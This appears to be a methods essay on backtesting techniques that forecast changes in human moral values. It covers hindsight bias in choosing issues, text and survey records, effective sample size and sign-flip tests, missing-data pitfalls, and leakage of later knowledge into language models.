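Stuart Armstrong raises the same worry in *for the past in some ways we are moral degenerates*, but he thinks history contains both progress and drift. The end of slavery helped people who had been treated badly, as almost anyone who knew the facts would agree. Changes in attitudes to honor and extended family are not so clearly improvements. People from the past might be appalled that we rarely see our second cousins and let the courts defend our honor. One reader objected that values that merely drift away from ours become different, not worse. Either way, a backtest that combines slavery and family visits into one score does not measure moral progress.

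In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes a way to look for a direction in how values change. If history pulls societies toward certain values, societies that reach those values should seldom abandon them for long, and other societies should gradually approach them. If values instead follow a random walk, trends should be temporary and go in both directions. Testing this would require records from many cultures over centuries.

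A reader replied that a random walk with momentum could look like a lasting trend. If each change has an 80% chance of going the same way as the one before, all eight transitions will go the same way 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the changes are independent. Schwitzgebel suggests comparing cultures for this reason. He also accepts that history could have a non-moral direction, for example one that reflected the dominance of capitalism.

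Anyone who claims that a method's output is what we ought to value has to defend that output with moral arguments, because a higher backtest score doesn't support the claim.

### Choosing issues with hindsight

Huemer lists war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonization as issues on which attitudes have become more liberal, and he finds it hard to think of an issue on which they have become less so. But he notes in the same paper that people in ancient Greece were more likely to accept homosexuality than people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today. Attitudes on that issue must have become less liberal at some point in between.

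**Hindsight selection** means choosing issues because of how they turned out. Successful reforms come to mind more easily than failed ones. In 1919 the United States ratified a constitutional amendment banning alcohol, and in 1920 it ratified one giving women the vote. A list of recent moral advances written in 1925 could easily have included both. The country repealed Prohibition in 1933, and a list written today would probably include only suffrage.

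Choosing test cases in hindsight can make a trivial method look excellent. Suppose 40 reform movements were active in some century and ten of them succeeded. A method that always predicts success gets all ten right if the tester includes only those famous successes. On the full list, it gets 25% right, while a method that always predicts failure gets 75%.

Explanations of moral change have the same weakness. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine Kumar and Campbell's theory that moral progress often happens because people notice and resolve inconsistencies in their moral beliefs. The historical cases include abolition and the declines of racism and homophobia. To test whether reasoning caused the change, researchers would also need cases where people reasoned just as much but attitudes stayed the same or became harsher. Rehren and Blunden add that something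 else could have caused both the better information and the change in attitudes. Economic growth, for instance, might make people more curious about other groups and more concerned for them.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions. ProgressGym's modern questions are unlikely to cover a moral issue that mattered in 1400 and later disappeared. Recent history is easier to sample fairly because nobody knows yet which changes will last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the present as a time when marginalized groups are winning rights while illiberal populism threatens democracy. A test covering these years should include both developments.

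### Surveys and printed text as records

Surveys are a better record of values than text, because a defined group of people answers a known question and the tester can estimate the sampling error. But surveys cover only recent decades, so testers have to infer values from text for earlier centuries.

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, did this with **word embeddings**, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They used separate embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, trained on a collection of about 850 billion words from Google Books. For each moral category *c*, they averaged the embeddings of typical words to get a central point m(c). The probability that a word with embedding *q* belongs to the category depends on its distance from that point:

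p(c | q) ∝ exp(−|q − m(c)|)

The method first estimates whether a word is morally relevant, then whether it is positive or negative, and then which of ten narrower categories fits best. When the researchers withheld the typical words one at a time, the method correctly classified 90% of them as positive or negative for the 1990s, while guessing would get 50% right.

In the early 1800s, "slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice. It moved steadily toward vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" went from negative to positive and became associated with fairness. Both results fit what historians know.

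"Gay" meant something like "spirited" in the 1800s and came to mean "homosexual" only in the 1930s. Its low moral relevance until modern times reflects this change in meaning, so the early figures don't measure what people thought of homosexuality. Other results are hard to interpret. The ten nouns that moved most sharply toward the negative side include "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion", and the researchers had no independent evidence to check these shifts against.

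They compared their estimates with a 2013 survey in which people from 40 countries judged eight topics, such as abortion. The estimates roughly matched the survey on which topics people found more acceptable. This only weakly supports using text in a backtest, because the comparison covers eight topics at one point in time. A backtest needs evidence that a change in the text reflects a change in people's views.

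In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) looked for a broader trend by measuring whether each of 84 words for people, animals and natural things was closer to words of concern, such as "compassion", or to words of indifference, such as "neglect". Between the 1830s and the 1990s, the 84 words moved modestly toward concern. Words for marginalized people moved more than words for family members and allies. But the researchers caution that embeddings and surveys don't match closely over time.

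The two studies aren't independent confirmation of each other, because their main results use the same embeddings from Google Books data. That collection contains only about 6% of all books published in English. A library collection also gives an unread book the same weight as a bestseller. For most of the period, authors needed education, time and a publisher. Enslaved people rarely had any of these, so the printed record of attitudes to slavery mostly leaves out their views.

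A change in the mix of sources, such as the arrival of legal documents in ProgressGym's record, can create a large false trend. Suppose legal documents approve of obeying the law in 80% of relevant passages and other books in 40%, and neither figure ever changes. A century with no legal documents scores 40%. If they make up 69% of the next century's text, as they do in ProgressGym's collection as a whole, the score is

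0.69 × 80% + 0.31 × 40% ≈ 68%

Approval seems to rise by 28 points although nobody has changed their mind. Testers can check for this by measuring the trend within one kind of source. Leach and colleagues repeated their analysis, using fewer words, on fiction alone and on American texts with a balanced mix of genres. They found almost the same trend in both, so a growing share of scientific books probably didn't cause the trend.

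Surveys can have similar problems if their wording or their way of reaching people changes. For recent decades, testers can compare changes in text with changes in survey answers on the same issue. If the two disagree, testers have little reason to trust the text for earlier centuries.

### Writing the plan

Before running any model, the tester should write down five things:

1. **The claim and the population.** "The method predicts changes in the views of US adults" is specific enough to test. "The method predicts human values" is not, especially if the record consists of English books.

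2. **The issues and the inclusion rule.** The rule should use only information from before the first scored transition. For a survey, it could include every moral question from the first wave, even those the pollster later dropped. For older periods, it could include every moral issue in a fixed set of petitions or parliamentary debates. The tester should also report how many of these issues have no later measurement, because pollsters and writers may lose interest in causes that fail.

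3. **The record.** The plan should name the surveys or texts and explain how the tester will handle changes in wording, sources and the meanings of words.

4. **The transitions.** The dates can decide whether the record contains a reversal. Snapshots of support for same-sex marriage in 1996 and 2026 show a single rise of 38 points. Adding 2023 turns this into a rise of 44 points and a fall of six. A tester who already knows the figures could choose whichever version suits the method, so a mechanical rule, such as using every available wave, is safer.

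5. **The direction of scoring.** For prediction, a forecast should score well if it is close to the later measurement, whichever way opinion moved. If the tester gives extra credit for liberal changes, or treats later values as better, the score includes a moral judgment that the plan should state and defend.

The tester should publish the dated plan before scoring begins. Dropping an issue or moving a snapshot after publication counts as another trial.

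## Counting how many independent observations the record contains

Once the plan fixes the transitions, the tester can count how many independent observations they provide. This number limits what the tester can conclude from any result, and it is usually far smaller than the number of rows in the data file.

### Why thousands of answers can amount to a few observations

Suppose a tester scores a method on 1,000 questions at each of eight transitions, giving 8,000 gains. Statisticians call the gains from one transition a cluster. The **intraclass correlation** *r* measures how similar the gains within a cluster are, as the share of all variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 if two gains from the same transition are no more alike than two from different transitions, and 1 if all gains within a transition are identical.

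The **effective sample size** is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For *n* observations in clusters of *m*, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

For the 8,000 gains, this gives:

| Correlation *r* within a transition | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 728 |
| 0.1 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |

Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical experiments, each cluster has 1,000 observations and the correlation is 0.01, which makes the correct standard errors about 3.3 times as large as the naive ones.

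Adding more questions per transition soon adds little, because as *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of transitions divided by *r*, which is 80 if *r* is 0.1. Going from 1,000 questions per transition to 5,000, about as many as ProgressGym has, raises it only from 79.3 to 79.9.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Guang Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a mathematics test for language models. The test's problems come from templates, each of which yields many variants with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score between draws was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Confidence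 intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, and the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The tester rarely knows *r* in advance and can't safely reuse the value from another measurement. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) found values from 0 to 0.29 across 112 characteristics of patients at 73 medical practices, in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. The effective sample size also depends on which statistic the tester is estimating. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

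A common remedy is clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language-model tests with related questions. These estimate the correlation from the data, but they need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50. With eight transitions, it is safer to average all the gains within each transition and analyze the eight averages. This works for any value of *r*, so there is no need to estimate it.

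### Neighboring centuries and related cultures

Eight transitions may still be worth fewer than eight independent observations, because long movements cross the boundaries between snapshots. If religion declines for three centuries, a method that extends trends can gain at several transitions for a single reason. Suppose the correlation between the gains at neighboring transitions is *c*, between gains two transitions apart *c*², and so on. Then

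n_eff = n / (1 + 2 · Σₖ (1 − k/n) · cᵏ)

where *k* runs from 1 to n − 1. If *c* is 0.3, eight transitions are worth about 4.7 independent ones. If *c* is 0.5, they are worth about 3.2.

Adding countries to the record may not add independent transitions, because countries influence their neighbors and inherit values from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this **Galton's problem**, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* summarizes his objection that traits from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. If Australia, Canada and New Zealand all inherited an attitude from Britain, they do not provide three independent confirmations of a theory about that attitude.

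Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found that geography and shared ancestry often explain more than half of the variation between nations in economic development and cultural values. They then simulated 236 nations with two characteristics that were similar among neighbors but had no causal connection to each other. An ordinary regression should have found a false connection 5% of the time, but when neighbors were strongly similar, it found one up to 77% of the time. Only 8% of the 50 highly cited studies of cultural values they reviewed tried to control for this problem. Their figures concern countries' values at a given time. Changes in values may be less closely related, but a tester who counts each country as a separate observation has to check whether they are.

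*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares how language models portray cultural change with results from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values every few years. The data include 134 national surveys from 40 countries, which give 94 changes between consecutive surveys of the same country. These changes all fall within the three intervals between four survey waves. If changes within the same interval had a correlation of 0.3, the 94 changes would provide about as much information as nine independent observations, and adding more countries could not raise that number above ten.

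Sampling error makes many of these changes hard to interpret. Daryani and colleagues tried to classify each country's path as stable, moving in one direction or reversing, but after allowing for the limited number of respondents, they could not classify 19 of the 40 countries.

### Thousands of rows and one tested transition

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast answers to the World Values Survey. They used three waves from each country, from 2007, 2012 and 2018 in China and from 2006, 2011 and 2017 in the United States. The models learned from the change between the first two waves and then forecast the third.

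The researchers divided respondents by sex, age, education and income and kept 28 Chinese and 23 American groups. Each group's answer to a question was the option its members chose most often. Of the questions in all three waves, 98 were usable for China and 111 for the United States. With one row for each group and question, that gives 28 × 98 = 2,744 Chinese rows and 23 × 111 = 2,553 American rows. Another 31 Chinese and 42 American questions appeared only in the last two waves, so the models had not trained on them.

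They compared three methods. The baseline, "Vanilla", gave a model only the group's characteristics and the year. The second method also supplied the group's previous answer and trained the model on the earlier transition. The third added news events. A program picked the three most relevant to the question's topic, and a language model described how they might have affected the group. The table gives the scores on questions the models had trained on. Multiple-choice answers had to match exactly, but a near miss on a ten-point scale earned partial credit.

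| Country and model | Group characteristics only | With previous answer | With previous answer and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Qwen3-14B | 59.8% | 71.2% | 81.8% |
| China, Llama3.1-8B | 46.5% | 53.1% | 77.4% |
| United States, GLM4-9B | 54.1% | 76.1% | 80.2% |

The largest improvement was 30.9 percentage points on these questions and 34.0 on the new ones. Both came from Llama3.1-8B on Chinese groups, where the baseline was especially weak.

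These improvements don't show that the method can forecast change, because the baseline was not given the previous answer. Pi and colleagues do not report a no-change baseline, the score from repeating that answer. If 82% of the Chinese groups' answers stayed the same between 2012 and 2018, repetition would do about as well as the best model. It would probably do even better on the ten-point scales, where a slightly wrong answer still earns partial credit. Anyone with the survey data can calculate this score, but until someone does, the study can't support a claim about prediction.

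There are two reasons to expect repetition to score well. First, recording only the most popular option hides most changes in opinion. For example, a fall in support for same-sex marriage from 71% to 65% would count as no change. Second, the values may be stable, which Pi and colleagues suggest may explain why the models sometimes did better on the new Chinese questions than on the old ones.

Another test used models without the extra training to check whether the choice of events mattered. Qwen3-14B scored 67.3% on Chinese groups with the previous answer alone, 72.2% with three matched events and 49.6% with three random ones. Matched events raised the score by 4.9 points and random events lowered it by 17.7, so most of the difference between the two comes from the harm done by irrelevant events.

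Some of the changes in the data are probably noise. Two Chinese groups had only six respondents in the first wave. If 60% of a group prefers one of two answers, a sample of six will have a majority for the less popular answer 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. The American group with the largest shift between the last two waves, young women with medium education and high incomes, had seven respondents in 2011 and 18 in 2017.

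Even with larger groups and a better baseline, the study would have only one test transition per country. All 2,744 Chinese rows come from the same six years, so they can't be used to estimate how much the method's gain would vary from one period to another. Guang Qiu found the same limit in a test of programming tasks. He tried to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole software projects, but when all 40 tasks came from a single project, none of the resulting intervals contained the true score.

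### Eight gains as a worked example

Suppose a method's gains over the no-change baseline at eight transitions, in hundredths of a point, are

5, 3, −2, 4, 6, 1, −1, 4

The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 2.88. The **performance ratio**, the counterpart of the Sharpe ratio in finance, is the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.87 here.

Each gain is an average over many questions. Suppose each transition has 1,000 questions, and gains on single questions have a standard deviation of 20 hundredths. If the tester treats all 8,000 questions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from 2.1 to 2.9, which makes the method look reliably useful. Using the eight averages instead gives an interval from 0.1 to 4.9, which barely excludes zero gain.

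The second interval assumes that gains follow a normal distribution, but eight numbers are too few to check this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximations for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. A **sign-flip test** doesn't use them. If the method is no better than the baseline, a gain of 5 should be as likely as a loss of 5. The tester therefore keeps the sizes of the eight gains, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give a total at least as high as the real one.

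There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The real gains add up to 20, and if all eight were positive they would add up to 26. Making a gain negative lowers the total by twice its size, so the total stays at 20 or more only if the sizes of the negative gains add up to 3 or less. The sizes are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, which leaves eight possibilities:

- no negative gains (one way)
- a single 1 (two ways)
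- both 1s (one way)
- the 2 (one way)
- the 3 (one way)
- the 2 and one of the 1s (two ways)

The one-sided p-value is therefore 8/256, or 0.031. A test that counted only the method's wins would give 0.14, because six or more wins out of eight happen fairly often by chance. The sign-flip test gives a lower value because the method's two losses were small.

This calculation treats the transitions as independent. If neighboring gains tend to have the same sign, a high total is more likely by chance, so 0.031 is too low. The calculation also assumes that the tester tried only one method. If the tester tried several, the result would need a correction.

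### The lowest possible p-value and the power of the test

The sign-flip test gives its lowest p-value when every gain is positive, because then only one combination of signs reaches the real total. That value depends only on the number of transitions:

| Transitions | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 |
| 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| 4 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

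Four transitions are therefore also too few for this test, however large the gains. The study by Pi and colleagues has one test transition per country, so its lowest possible p-value is 0.5 for each country, or 0.25 combined if China and the United States count as independent.

A test can also miss a method that really works. Its **power** is the probability that it detects a real advantage of a given size. If gains are independent and follow a normal distribution, a sign-flip test on eight transitions at the 0.05 level has roughly this power:

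| True performance ratio | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.87 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 80% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power. With eight transitions, this requires a mean gain of about one standard deviation, so the method would have to beat the baseline at about 84% of transitions. If the true mean gain were half a standard deviation, the tester would need about 27 transitions, or 27 centuries at one snapshot per century. A failed test with eight transitions is therefore weak evidence against a modest advantage.

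Low power also makes the successes misleading. With eight transitions, a method typically needs an observed ratio of about 0.67 or more to pass. A method with a true ratio of 0.3 can therefore pass only if chance raises its observed ratio to more than twice the true one.

### Simulated histories with a known answer

Before using up the real record, the tester can try the whole procedure on simulated histories. The tester writes a rule for how values change, uses it to generate thousands of nine-snapshot histories, and runs the method, the baseline and the statistical test on each. Because the tester wrote the rule, they know the correct result in advance.

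Two kinds of simulation are useful. In the first, values follow a random walk, so the no-change baseline is the best possible forecast and any method should pass at most 5% of the time. A higher rate means the test produces too many false alarms, as ordinary regression did in Claessens and colleagues' simulations. In the second, the rule that generates the values contains a pattern a good method could find, and the pass rate measures the test's power.

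A simple rule shows how demanding the second kind can be. Suppose values rise by a steady drift *d* at each transition, plus an independent random shock *e* with standard deviation *s*. A perfect method knows the drift and misses only by the shock, while the no-change baseline misses by both. If the score is the squared miss with a minus sign, the gain is

(d + e)² − e² = d² + 2de

Its mean is d² and its standard deviation is 2ds, so the performance ratio is d/(2s). If the drift is half the size of a typical shock, the perfect method has a ratio of 0.25 and passes about 15% of the time. For the method to pass 80% of the time, the drift would have to be twice the size of a typical shock. A tester who sees this before running the real test can choose another score, look for more transitions or give up the claim.

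Simulated histories can't show that real values follow the rule used to generate them. A method that extends trends will do well in histories with steady drift because the tester put the drift there. The false-alarm rate also depends on the tester's assumptions. In the simulations by Claessens and colleagues, it rose with the assumed similarity between neighbors. The real record still contains only eight transitions, however many histories are simulated.

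### How missing data reversed a historical finding

Records of past beliefs have gaps, and with so few observations, how researchers fill those gaps can decide the result. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) reported that gods who punish immoral behavior tend to appear only after a society grows to around a million people. Its data came from Seshat, a databank that codes the features of past societies century by century.

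*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, or 61%, were originally marked as unknown. The analysis it re-examined had recoded all of them as absent. Only 12 observations recorded a known absence. Moralizing gods were present in 96% of the cases with evidence either way, but in only 37% of all cases after the recoding.

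The unknown values came mostly from small societies without writing, so recoding them as absent almost guaranteed that moralizing gods would seem to arrive late. In Hawaii, moralizing gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrive and write down what the islanders believe. Only one of the 12 regions in the main analysis had a recorded absence of these gods before their first recorded presence.

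The original analysis found that societies grew in complexity faster before the gods first appeared than after. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest unit in the data, the result reversed, with a test statistic of 3.44 instead of −4.87. The reversal isn't solid evidence for the opposite theory either, because in several regions the gods arrived with conquerors, and the databank listed the whole empire's population as the conquered region's. The recorded population of the Deccan in India went from 20,000 to 18 million and back to 20,000 in two centuries. Without the six regions affected by conquest or missionaries, growth before and after the gods appeared did not clearly differ (p = 0.19).

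The original test also overstated the number of independent observations. According to the critics' supplement, it treated 400 data points from 12 regions as independent. When the critics grouped the data by region, the slowdown after the gods' appearance was no longer statistically significant.

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper. In a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2021), they expanded the databank, changed their statistical method and again concluded that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. The historical question remains in dispute. The original data could not settle it because the answer depended on what the researchers assumed about the values missing from the data.

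In a backtest of changing values, the tester faces the same choice whenever an early century has no text on an issue. Silence about cruelty to animals doesn't show that people were indifferent to it. The plan should keep "unknown" separate from "absent" and specify how the tester will treat unknown values. The tester should then repeat the analysis without the doubtful snapshots and with uncertain dates moved by one period. In the eight-gain example, losing one transition can change the verdict. If the record for the transition with the gain of 6 were unusable, seven transitions would remain and the p-value would rise from 0.031 to 8/128, or 0.063.

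## Keeping later knowledge out of the test

A method that already contains the outcomes can beat the no-change baseline at all eight transitions without any skill. **Leakage** is information from after the test date that reaches the method, the stand-in model or the choice of questions. It is hard to avoid in a historical backtest because nearly all language models have learned from modern text, which describes how the past turned out.

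### How later knowledge gets in

There are four main routes:

- **The stand-in model.** If modern values survive in ProgressGym's century models, which are based on Llama 3, the centuries look more alike than they were. Suppose 20% of people accepted some practice in one century and 60% in the next, and 90% accept it today. If each stand-in's answers are an even mix of its own century and the present, the measured figures are 55% and 75%, and a change of 40 points shrinks to 20.
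- **The tools that prepare the record.** ProgressGym relied on Mistral-7B and GPT-4 for this work, and a modern translator may choose words with modern connotations. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that modern image-reading models transcribe old pages more accurately than earlier software but sometimes insert modern facts.
- **The questions.** People who know what happened choose what to ask, and the question itself can give away the answer.
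- **The method under test.** A method usually works by updating an AI model, which has a training history of its own. In ProgressGym, this model also descends from Llama 3.

Training text can leak an answer without stating it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that later events both decide an outcome and shape what people write afterwards. Novels, court rulings and advice columns from 1970 can therefore leak the attitudes recorded in a survey from that year, even if none of them mentions the survey.

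### Questions and searches that give away the answer

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examine backtests in which language models forecast news events in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They compare such a test to a visit from a time traveler. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. They call this logical leakage. Because of it, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another required no forecasting. In a third dataset, researchers had generated the questions from news reports after the events, and even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

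The choice of questions can give away the answers in a test of changing values. Suppose a tester asks whether support for various reforms will ever exceed 50%, and keeps only the questions whose answers are already known. If support for a reform hasn't passed 50%, it might still do so later, so that question is dropped. The answer to every remaining question is therefore yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could verify the answer whichever way it turned out. Asking whether support exceeded 50% in a 2023 survey meets that standard.

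A method that searches the web can find later knowledge even if the tester restricts the search to old pages. Websites update pages without changing their dates, and search engines rank old pages with present-day algorithms. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

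*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much later information enters models' forecasts. It splits the models' explanations for their forecasts into single claims, dates each claim, and weights it by its influence on the forecast. On 827 questions that the models could not have memorized, later information made up at most 0.6% of the weighted claims without search, but 16.7% to 18.5% with date-restricted search. A safer test lets the method search only a fixed archive of reliably dated documents, using simple keyword matching.

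Developers' stated training cutoffs are not reliable boundaries either. Paleka and colleagues note that a cutoff may cover only the main training text, and the developer may have collected users' preferences later. This is a serious problem for a test of values, because preference data train a model to give answers people like now. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody has since changed the model or its standing instructions.

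### Prompted and fine-tuned stand-ins

The simplest stand-in is a modern model instructed to answer as if it were, say, 1913. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on facts the models demonstrably knew. GPT-4o kept to the cutoff 65% of the time when a question asked directly about a later event, and 51% of the time when later events affected the answer only indirectly. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the second figure to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. The best prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, reached 66%. Most questions about values are indirect in this way, because later events change what people find acceptable without appearing in the question.

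Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared prompting with fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. Another model estimated the date of each continuation from its prose. The estimates for the real passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages worked no better than giving it one. The output of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, closely matched the real passages.

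A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages matched them just as closely, so the researchers designed a harder test using 250 passages on topics that people understood differently at the time. One topic was beriberi, which many writers then thought was a fungal disease. Experts saw a real passage alongside three models' answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one.

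| Source | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| Real passage | 56% |

The experts chose the real passage 83 times and the fine-tuned answer 45 times. If the two had been indistinguishable, the experts would have chosen each about equally often. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliably simulating the past may require training a model on period text from the start.

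Their tests cover style and factual knowledge more than values. Attitudes were also hard for the experts to judge, and the researchers give the example "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" ProgressGym's stand-ins were trained on far more old text than these fine-tuned models, so they may be less anachronistic. But the stand-ins also began as modern models, and all nine gave similar answers about moral foundations.

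### Models trained only on old text

A **period-trained model** learns from scratch, using only text written before a fixed date. It has no later knowledge to suppress, except what it learns from later text included by mistake. The table compares three such models. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Tuning for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
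| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 98% from Harvard Library books | Answers built from old texts, with help from modern models |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, patents and other sources | Old reference books, then feedback and conversations from Claude models |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Texts from before the cutoff |

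In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) checked TypewriterLM against a list of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. They first measured the probability the model assigned to a short description of each event. It was generally lower for events after the model's 1913 cutoff, whereas a modern model showed no such drop. They then asked the model about 1,744 of the events. The version with the most tuning data gave the right year and a correct account for 6.2% of the events up to 1913, and for one of the 1,168 later events.

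That single answer probably understates the leakage. If the model can recall only about 6% of the events in its training text, one recalled event suggests that about 16 leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals catalogued under the year the series began.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar probability check on Talkie with nearly 5,000 events and found a rise after 1930. They had also filtered the training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still has some knowledge of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It gave no fully correct answer about events after 1930 in the recall test by Luo and colleagues, so a model can pass such a test and still contain later knowledge.

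*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, gives the size and cutoffs of Ranke-4B. Daniel Göttlich, one of the model's makers, described the safeguards in an online discussion (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). The team drops documents whose dates are uncertain in the source and uses the latest date when a document has several. During training, it checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than prompted ones, but they give no figures for the comparison.

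Tuning a period-trained model to answer questions can reintroduce modern influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Talkie's answers during its tuning, and Talkie then trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version answered in listicles after the rating stage, and the same process could change a model's moral judgments. TypewriterLM's makers restricted the answers in its tuning data to words from the old source texts, plus common function words. But Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and modern models helped select the examples.

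A tester can skip this stage if the test has fixed answers. The tester shows the untuned model a few completed questions, then compares the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer to the next question. Zhang and Stadie obtained yes-or-no forecasts from an untuned model this way.

The training text needs its own audit. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with an intended cutoff of 1840. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After Liu redated and cleaned the collection, a search for the markers that the cleaning rules used found almost no late material, but this showed only that the rules had run. A search for other markers found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor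 from 1924. None of Liu's tests on the trained model revealed this late material.

### Why comparing scores before and after a cutoff fails

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier events, testers take this as a sign that it memorized them. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is uninformative.

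They tested five leading models on questions from a public forecasting benchmark. For each model, they used only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after its cutoff, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. They split the questions at the middle date and scored each forecast by how much its squared error improved on that of a crowd of human forecasters. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions, so the standard check would have wrongly flagged them for leakage.

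The cause is probably that a model knows more about the months just before its cutoff than about anything later, so it can forecast the next few months better than the following year. This knowledge is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate the two. Let *m* be the model's average squared error on questions from before its cutoff, and let m₀ be the error it would have made with legitimate knowledge alone. The **inflation** caused by leakage is

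B = m₀ − m

The backtest measures *m* but not *m₀*. If *m* is 0.15, the model could have an *m₀* of 0.15 and no leakage, or an *m₀* of 0.25 and an inflation of 0.10, and its forecasts could be exactly the same in both cases. Because the squared error on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the estimate of *m* more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

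Scores from after the cutoff can't show by themselves whether there was leakage before it, because the error a method would make without leakage may change over time in any way. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't need to memorize an outcome to gain from leakage. Zhang and Stadie model a partial leak as a pull toward the truth. If *h* is the honest forecast, *y* the outcome and *w* the strength of the pull, the actual forecast is

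p = (1 − w) · h + w · y

The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest one, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times as large. The leak therefore removes this share of the squared error:

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, half the leaked signal gives 75% of the full inflation. The share is 51% with w = 0.3 and 19% with w = 0.1.

The same algebra applies to survey percentages. Suppose that in 2023 a method without leakage would have repeated the latest figure for same-sex marriage, 71%. Its forecast for 2026 would have missed by six points, for a squared error of 36, the same as the no-change baseline. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 68% and reduces the squared error to 9, so the method's gain of 27 comes entirely from leakage. Scoring by absolute error reduces the problem, because this leak then produces half the inflation of a full leak instead of three quarters.

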